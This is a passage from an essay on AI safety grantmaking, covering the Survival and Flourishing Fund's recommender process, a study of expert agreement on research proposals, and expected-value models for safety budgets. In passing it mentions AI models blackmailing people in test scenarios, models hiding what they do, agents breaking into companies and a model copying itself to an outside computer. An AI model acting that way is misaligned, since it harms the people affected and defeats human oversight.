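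The example also shows how to cheat. If Ana pretends the laboratory is worthless, the software will spend all her money on the training programme, and Ben will pay for the laboratory. This outcome is worth 24 points by Ana's real valuations, instead of 22. Mowshowitz concedes that people can manipulate the system a little, but thinks it would be obvious. Ben would probably ask why Ana had given a good laboratory a zero.

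One enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get a group funded. This helps unusual ideas that a committee would reject, but it also helps applicants who exaggerate. If each of twelve recommenders independently had a 5% chance of believing a misleading application, the chance that at least one would believe it would be 46%. Discussion should lower that figure, because the others can object.

The fund also uses a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves, so a group that many recommenders like moderately can get money too. In 2025 the simulated recommender accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for the research organisation FAR AI.

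### What went wrong in 2026

The method only works if recommenders have time to read the applications and understand their own curves. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one of that year's recommenders complained that they often did neither. The fund had asked them to spend an hour skimming 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each, or 18 to 24 seconds per application. The recommender read no application in full, and said that others often relied on AI summaries.

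Some of the curves were probably also wrong. An experienced recommender had drawn them as if no group could make good use of more than about $1.7 million, and changed some after the critic objected. Even if software combines such curves perfectly, it can produce grants that nobody would have chosen.

Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company behind the fund, replied that recommenders had to form an opinion on only 50 of the applications and that they did divide up the work. He also confirmed that the software had lost parts of the critic's notes. The critic still thought the fund's decisions were "moderately good", and guessed that they achieved over half of what a better system could with the same budget. Recommenders had faced time limits before. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that he had spent far more than the required hours as a recommender and still could not seriously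 investigate every promising application.

In September 2026 the company admitted to a more serious problem. According to Manifund, Ashkie wrote that the year's process had caused confusion, delayed decisions and angered some evaluators. The company had also overruled the evaluators' combined opinions by refusing to pass on some grants they had recommended.

Part of the confusion concerned a panel of nine outside organisations, which the company asked for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The company had told recommenders that the panel could approve or veto grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the panel only gives advice, and Ashkie takes responsibility for the mistake.

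The correction leaves a conflict of interest. The company chose the panel from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding. Only four of the nine organisations have agreed to be named, and three of those four received funding recommendations in the 2025 round: FAR AI, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for AI Safety. Such groups know the field well, but they may compete with the applicants for money. The company shows each organisation's opinion only to its own staff and the donors. Confidentiality makes it easier to criticise a colleague's project, but it also prevents a rejected applicant from finding out whether a rival opposed the grant.

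Lightcone Commons is trying to speed up grantmaking. Its application has four required questions, and it hopes to make grants monthly instead of yearly. But its evaluators earn 2% of the money that passes through them, which gives them a reason to impress donors as well as to choose good projects. Mowshowitz, who recommends the platform, is one of the evaluators.

### How often experts agree

Public programmes usually rely on expert review. Specialists score proposals separately, a panel compares the scores, and officials fund the best proposals they can afford. Independent reviewers are especially important to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, because AI companies provide part of its money and the institute has not published how much each backer gives. But even reviewers with no ties to those companies may not be able to tell which proposals are good.

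*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experienced safety researchers agree when they score research proposals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to questions such as why defences that do well in tests fail against real attackers. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and could change their scores.

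Before discussion, when one researcher preferred a proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not increase agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only when the first researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons.

To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time. They asked AI models to choose between the proposals in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Most of the others did no better than chance.

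The 77% figure therefore applies to easy cases. A funder with two similar proposals should not expect one expert's opinion to predict another's. The funder would do better to ask experts how sure they are, and to rely on them mainly when they are confident and have talked to somebody who might disagree.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one of them did not know about earlier work. More care could fix those problems. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how AI would behave or whether a technique would work, and 21% came from different views about what makes a project valuable. Careful reading will not settle these disagreements, and they are probably the ones that matter most when a funder is choosing between whole approaches to safety.

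A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. This matches the schedule, which gave them 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them. Experts who spent a day on each might agree more often. But ten minutes is still about 25 times as long as the Survival and Flourishing Fund allowed for a first look.

A larger limitation is that Baig and colleagues measured only agreement, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. The researchers came from two organisations in the same small field, so they could share a mistaken idea of good research and still score well on agreement.

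### How to check an interested source

Since expert opinion is so uncertain, funders need checks that don't depend on whether they like a proposal or trust the person behind it. Navaie suggests several, including independent replication, plans recorded in advance, rewards for finding flaws and full disclosure of funding. Safety researchers rarely use independent replication. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is tiny and Navaie was the only person assessing the papers, but even a generous estimate puts the share of independently checked papers below about 28%.

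The first two checks guard against a researcher who tries 50 scenarios and publishes only the one in which a model blackmails somebody. If a harmless model has a 2% chance of looking dangerous in each scenario because of its wording, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 scenarios is 64%. A researcher who had published the plan beforehand would have to report that the other 49 scenarios showed nothing. If a second team repeated the alarming scenario with new wording, it would have only a 2% chance of getting the same false result.

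Navaie recommends at least one "hostile" replication of every major safety claim, by a second team that assumes the claim is wrong and tries to prove that. Such replication is expensive, and any researcher who does it voluntarily will publish later than rivals who don't. A funder can remove that disadvantage by requiring it of everyone and paying for it.

Groups that campaign or train people have no experiment for others to repeat, but they can record predictions. Before it gets a grant, a training programme could write down how many of its graduates it expects to be working in AI safety two years later, and what number would count as failure. GiveWell criticised the Singularity Institute partly because it set few such goals. People who warn about AI can also record predictions. Jacob Coxon's fear that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 will be hard to score, because people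 will disagree about what "out of control" means. It would be much easier to check a prediction that, by a certain date, a named test will show a model copying itself to an outside computer.

Funders also have to decide how to pay sceptics. If they pay only when a sceptic finds a flaw, sceptics have a reason to exaggerate small ones. A fixed fee avoids this but gives them less reason to look hard. A modest fee with a bonus for flaws that a third party confirms would be a reasonable compromise. Field's results suggest that suitable people are not rare, since at least a fifth of those experts thought both that the risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Such people would be more likely than a committed safety researcher to notice an exaggerated claim, and less likely than an outright opponent to dismiss a sound one.

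Funding disclosure is the easiest check but also the weakest, because it shows readers where bias might come from but not whether it changed the result. A disclosure is also incomplete if it leaves out the donors' own stakes in AI companies.

Navaie also recommends that researchers disclose any access that an independent team would not get. Disclosure matters most for claims about unreleased models, because outsiders cannot repeat the experiments without access. Before paying for such research, a funder could ask the company to give a second team the same access.

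## How to work out whether safety funding is justified

Suppose two researchers each ask for $1 million to study whether AI models can tell when they are being tested. One is worried about extinction, and the other wants a promotion. If both would run the same experiments equally well, the two grants are worth the same. A funder can therefore decide whether to pay for safety work without settling why people warn about AI. Motives still matter indirectly, because they can bias the numbers applicants provide, and funders often rely on some of those numbers to judge a grant's value.

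### The inputs

Expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. To estimate it for safety spending, a funder needs the cost (*C*) and five other inputs:

- *p*, the probability of catastrophe if nobody spends the money.
- *r*, the share of that risk the funded work removes. If the risk falls from 1% to 0.99%, *r* is 1%, although the risk has fallen by only 0.01 percentage points. Confusing the two would change the answer a hundredfold.
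- *V*, the value of what a catastrophe would destroy.
- *a*, the additionality, meaning the share of the work's effect that would not have happened without this money.
- *h*, the harm the spending does, measured as an increase in the same risk.

The net benefit is then *p* × (*a* × *r* − *h*) × *V* − *C*.

Governments already put a value on lives when they set rules for roads and pollution. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that figure the value of a statistical life.

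Additionality is easy to overstate. GiveWell imagines a charity that asks 50 million donors for $1 each, on condition that all the others give too. The charity could tell every donor that their dollar "leverages" $50 million, though the donors together have given only $50 million. GiveWell also warns that a funder can claim its gift depends on someone else's when it would have given anyway. If a donor pays for work that another funder would have covered, the gift's effect is whatever the other funder does with the money it saves.

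Funding does harm or good only to the extent that it changes what would have happened anyway. Moskovitz and Tuna backed OpenAI and Anthropic "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money", as Tuna told Forbes India. If their money helped the companies survive, it may have sped up the AI race as well as the safety research. If the companies would have grown just as fast without it, the money did little harm but also little good.

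### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the United States spends $10 billion on AI safety, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the spending removes 1% of that risk. The chance of catastrophe falls by 1 in 10,000, which saves 33,000 lives in expectation in a population of 330 million. At $13 million per life, the benefit is about $430 billion, or 43 times the cost.

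The spending would break even at a much lower risk, about 0.023%, or 1 in 4,300, so a legislator who thinks the risk is 0.1% instead of 1% should still approve it. But the result depends just as much on how effective the spending is, as the table shows.

| Case | Expected benefit | Risk at which $10bn breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $430bn | 0.023% |
| Half the effect would have happened anyway | $215bn | 0.047% |
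| The money removes 0.01% of the risk, not 1% | $4.3bn | 2.3% |
| It removes 0.01%, and half would have happened anyway | $2.1bn | 4.7% |
| Starting case, but half would have happened anyway and the spending adds 0.6% to the risk | −$43bn | never |

If the money removes only 0.01% of the risk, the spending isn't justified, even though the danger is the same. In the last row, safety research adds slightly more risk by speeding up AI than it removes by making AI safer, so spending the $10 billion leaves the country worse off. Someone can therefore accept that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and still reasonably oppose a particular safety budget.

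### Charles Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their activities, to respond to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year.

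That is what people should pay to remove the whole risk, so Jones, an economist at Stanford, builds a model to allow for spending that removes only part of it. In the baseline case, a 1% risk of extinction arrives once, after ten years. Half of that risk can't be removed at any level of spending, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The baseline case gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

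Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, such as risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

These results look much too high on the paper's own assumptions. GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. That spending reduces risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The equations appear to compare the value of a life with one year of spending, although the plan lasts ten years. If we count all ten years, even the first dollar in the baseline case buys only about 41 cents of benefit, so the best choice would be to spend nothing.

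Some safety spending can still be worthwhile on the corrected numbers if the starting risk is above about 2.5%. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites had median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The baseline is also very pessimistic about the effect of spending, since spending a full year's GDP, about $28 trillion, removes only a quarter of a percentage point of risk. The published version of Jones's chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered. For that conclusion to hold, the risk would have to be higher than in the baseline, or safety work much cheaper.

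### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are more optimistic about what money can do. They consider a ten-year package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and calculate its value in four steps:

1. They combine published estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord into a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people in the next century. That gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years.
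2. They assume that the package costs less than $400 billion and lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. That saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses.
4. They assume that the government pays at the start and the benefits come ten years later, and discount them by 7% a year. The benefits are then worth $646 billion.

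About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

Most of these assumptions are cautious, but the 0.1-point cut in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and say it seems plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The package would fail their test if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points. In Jones's baseline, lowering the risk by 0.1 points would cost about $9 trillion, more than 20 times what Shulman and Thornley assume. The two papers cover different dangers, so their cost figures need not match, but neither figure is based on measurements of what safety work has achieved.

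The package also consists mostly of pandemic spending. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, so the package could pass the test even if the AI spending achieved nothing. To pass on its own, the $10 billion would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That reduction seems small, but the evidence that AI spending would achieve it is weaker than the evidence for pandemic spending. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century, so Shulman and Thornley can defend the pandemic spending without estimating the risk of anything unprecedented, but there is no comparable record for AI.

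### What the models leave out

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the risk is only around 1%. It concludes that the world invests far too little in safety. But it compares a risky world with one in which AI is certain to go well, so the 10% is what society should be willing to pay to remove the risk completely, which nobody is offering to do. To use this figure to justify a safety budget, someone would also have to show how much of the risk that budget would remove.

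*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also criticizes this kind of work for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. A careful estimate of *p* should multiply the chance that such a system is misaligned by the chance that it would then have reason to do harm.

Unlike research grants, safety measures that delay AI also delay its benefits. In a separate presentation, Jones (2025) asked how great a one-time chance of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. People who valued extra income highly would accept 33%. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, because extra income is worth little to someone who is already rich. But if AI also cured enough diseases to halve the death rate, even the cautious group would accept about 25%. Anyone who proposes a long pause should therefore count the deaths that earlier cures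 would have prevented.

### Why a donor faces a harder test

In the worked example, the United States pays about $303,000 for each American life it saves, far less than the $13 million at which the government values a life. But a donor can give the money to anyone, and saving a life costs far less elsewhere. GiveWell has estimated that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves one life from malaria.

Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, and a donor should count them all. The same $10 billion then saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Bed nets are still two and a half times as cost-effective. If the risk is 3%, the cost per life falls to about $4,200, and safety is slightly better value than nets. If half the work would have happened anyway, that cost doubles, and nets are better value again. A government can justify the spending on almost any serious estimate of the risk,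 but a donor who cares only about people alive today needs roughly accurate inputs.

Counting people who have not been born yet makes safety funding look much better, which can be enough to change a donor's decision. Critics have found the most serious problems with this step.

### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. You are almost certain he is lying, but however small the chance that he is telling the truth, he can name a number of victims large enough to make paying look like the better bet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward is worth betting on. The Singularity Institute's supporters made much the same argument to Karnofsky.

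The worked example doesn't depend on that trick, because it uses a 1% risk and the lives of 330 million people. A single grant may still look like a mugging, because if $10 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, a $1 million grant lowers it by about 1 in 100 million. But a $1 million section of a sea wall also does very little by itself to protect a city, and the city is still right to build the wall if the whole wall would probably work. This defence fails if nobody has good evidence that the whole programme would work, because the donor is then relying only on the size of the disaster.

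### Karnofsky on rough estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky used a beer-rating website to explain why a bigger claim can deserve less weight. The site added ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the overall average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews would get 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would get 4.70. The first beer would rank lower despite its higher average, because three reviews are weak evidence.

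Karnofsky wanted donors to treat charities in the same way. They should start with what they would expect of a typical project and move towards a new estimate only as far as its reliability warrants. Dario Amodei, years before he co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If both the starting view and the error in the estimate follow bell curves, then:

weight on the new estimate = spread² of the starting view ÷ (spread² of the starting view + spread² of the error)

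Suppose a donor expects a charity's work to have a value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the charity claims a value of 10. If the error in the claim also has a standard deviation of 1, the donor should give the claim a weight of 1/2 and estimate the value at 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the weight falls to 1/101 and the estimate to about 0.1. If a Pascal's mugger raises his claim to 1,000 without better evidence, the standard deviation of the error rises to 1,000 too, and the donor's estimate falls to about 0.001.

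This is a good reply to the mugger, but it is too harsh on unusual projects. A bell curve with a spread of 1 makes a true value of 10 all but impossible, so the donor has nearly decided the question before looking at any evidence. Real projects differ far more than that. Suppose 1 project in 1,000 is worth 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, and half of these exceptional projects pass a test that 1% of ordinary projects also pass. A project that passes has about a 5% chance of being exceptional, so its expected value is about 49 times that of an ordinary project. The donor should cut the claimed value of 1,000 times by about 95%, but should probably still fund the project.

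Karnofsky objected to rough numbers, not to existential risk as a cause. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes a little further, arguing that people should hesitate more over a bet when they are less sure of the reasoning behind it, even if the probability is the same. One practical reason is that an unsure donor can often pay someone to check the reasoning first.

### Thorstad on the value of the future

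Nick Bostrom has argued that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ lives. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that calculations like this exaggerate the benefit by many orders of magnitude.

Bostrom's reduction is larger than it sounds because it applies to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to stay below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century. A grant made today might lower the risk for the next few decades, but it can hardly control what happens over ten million centuries.

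Thorstad also objects that saving humanity from one danger leaves it exposed to the others. If the risk is 20% in every century, people can expect only about four more centuries. At 10 billion lives per century, that is 40 billion future lives, not the 50,000 trillion that the philosopher William MacAskill's figures imply. Thorstad recalculated a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. On the most favourable of the estimate's three models, the programme saved a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. With a 20% background risk, the cost rose to between $50 and $200, or to between $250 and $1,000 if the programme lowered the risk in this century only. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

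The population may also shrink. Demographers project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman.

This doesn't affect Shulman and Thornley's argument or the worked example, because both count only people alive now or soon to be born. But it weakens the claim that safety must take priority over every other cause because the future is so large. The usual reply is that the present is unusually dangerous, and that the risk will fall to almost nothing once people have learned to control AI and other technologies. If so, surviving this century would make a very long future likely. But that further assumption needs its own evidence. Without the assumption, people who think the world will always be very dangerous have a weaker long-run case for preventing any one disaster than people who think it is fairly safe.

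### Narayanan and Kapoor on probabilities

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to an earlier step, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound way to estimate *p*. Insurers can predict car crashes from past crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of how people might lose control of AI. Estimates of *p* therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies enormously.

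In a 2022 tournament, experts spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among people with a strong record of forecasting other events, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave figures close to zero.

A good forecasting record is also weak evidence that someone's estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with an otherwise identical one who never gives a probability below 1%. On a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show that the second was worse. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare disasters for a whole career without anyone detecting it from the scores.

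How much this disagreement matters depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the worked example, the spending breaks even at a risk of 0.023%, far below both medians, so a legislator doesn't need to know who is right. If the spending removed only 0.01% of the risk, the break-even point would be 2.3%, and the typical AI expert would approve the spending while the typical forecaster would reject it. Better evidence about what safety work achieves would make the argument over probabilities less important.

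A reader replied to the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low, or that restrictions on AI would make it worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. The reply is fair, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against restrictions than against research. They say that governments need reasons the public can accept before limiting anyone's freedom, and they support policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. Research on stopping AI agents from breaking into other companies would qualify, since agents have already done this.

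Another reader pointed out that it is unclear what "no safety work" would mean as a baseline, because AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A climate scientist, by contrast, can estimate what happens if nobody cuts emissions. The unclear baseline makes *a* as hard to determine as *p*, particularly for research that companies also want.

### What the next dollar buys

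Funders usually pay for the cheapest and most effective measures first, so each extra dollar tends to achieve less. Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost* reports that the cost of saving one more child from disease or hunger could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more as new money arrives from AI companies. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving considers this good news because donors will already have paid for the cheaper measures, such as bed nets.

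The main philanthropic funders of AI safety expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If each doubling of the budget removes the same amount of risk, then after the budget triples, the next dollar removes a third as much risk as before. Returns would fall more slowly if researchers could spend the extra money on computing power, and faster if too few people can run good projects. According to WFTV, a widely shared estimate is that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to giving for all causes. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told the broadcaster that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

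A budget can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole and still be too big. In this example, the risk is again 1%, but safety work is less effective than before.

| Spending | Share of the risk removed | Benefit | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $2bn | 0.03% | $12.9bn | +$10.9bn |
| Next $3bn | 0.01% | $4.3bn | +$1.3bn |
| Last $5bn | 0.005% | $2.1bn | −$2.9bn |
| **All $10bn** | **0.045%** | **$19.3bn** | **+$9.3bn** |

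The country would do better to stop at $5 billion, even though a campaigner could truthfully say that the full $10 billion produces almost twice its cost in benefits. A study of whether past safety spending was worthwhile therefore cannot show that a larger budget would be.

Donors could save some of the money for later, but their fortunes depend heavily on AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude. Another thought the loss might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. A donor who expects dangerous AI soon has a strong reason to spend now, even at lower returns.

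The same reasoning applies to individual grants. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The general case for AI safety is almost no help in judging whether that grant was a good one, because two organisations can cite the same 1% risk in their applications even if only one of them would reduce it, and then only slightly. A funder would need to ask what Redwood found that OpenAI and Hugging Face would not have found themselves, and whether any company changed its practices as a result.

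### Which number to distrust

Applicants have the most room to exaggerate *r*, the share of the risk that their project would remove. A company or campaigner may exaggerate *p*, but a funder can compare their figure with estimates from forecasters who have nothing to gain from alarm. Government agencies publish values for a life, and other funders can say whether they would have paid for the work. To check *r*, a funder has no forecasting tournament or official figure, and often no similar past project. The applicant also usually knows the work better than anyone else. Applicants have little reason to mention *h*.

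As Karnofsky warned, donors who simply fund the highest estimate reward charities for disclosing as little as possible about how their work is going. A funder can start to correct this by asking how the estimate was calculated.

Suppose an applicant wants $10 million to build a tool that catches models hiding what they are doing, and says it would remove 0.5% of the risk. That may be true if the tool works and every leading company uses it. But if there is a 30% chance that it works, a 20% chance that the companies then adopt it, and a 50% chance that nobody else would have built it, the expected reduction is 0.015%. The applicant's figure is more than 30 times too high, though the applicant may have been sincere. Other people can check most of the steps. An independent engineer can judge whether the tool is likely to work, and the companies can say whether they would use it.

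Sometimes the applicant cannot break the number down. The funder can then compare it with what similar money usually achieves. In the worked example, $10 billion removed 1% of the risk, so $10 million should remove about 0.001%. Suppose an applicant claims 0.1%, which is 100 times as much. An interested source needs two corrections, one for bias and one for error:

1. The funder looks at how earlier claims by similar applicants turned out. If they were typically ten times too high, the claim falls from 0.1% to 0.01%.
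2. The funder then applies Karnofsky's adjustment, using multiples instead of differences. If projects typically vary by a factor of ten, and claims are also typically wrong by a factor of ten, the best guess lies halfway between 0.001% and 0.01% on that scale, at about 0.003%. If claims are typically wrong by a factor of 100, it is about 0.0016%.

The project still looks better than average, but its estimated benefit is 30 to 60 times smaller than the applicant claimed. The funder should fund it before an average project, but not before one with strong evidence for 0.005%. If the applicant publishes results that others can repeat, the likely error shrinks and the claim deserves more weight, so applicants have a reason to be open rather than make bold promises.

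Before discounting an estimate for optimism, a funder should ask whether the applicant has already done so. If the funder cut every estimate by the same factor, an applicant who had already cut theirs tenfold would lose out to one who had made no correction.
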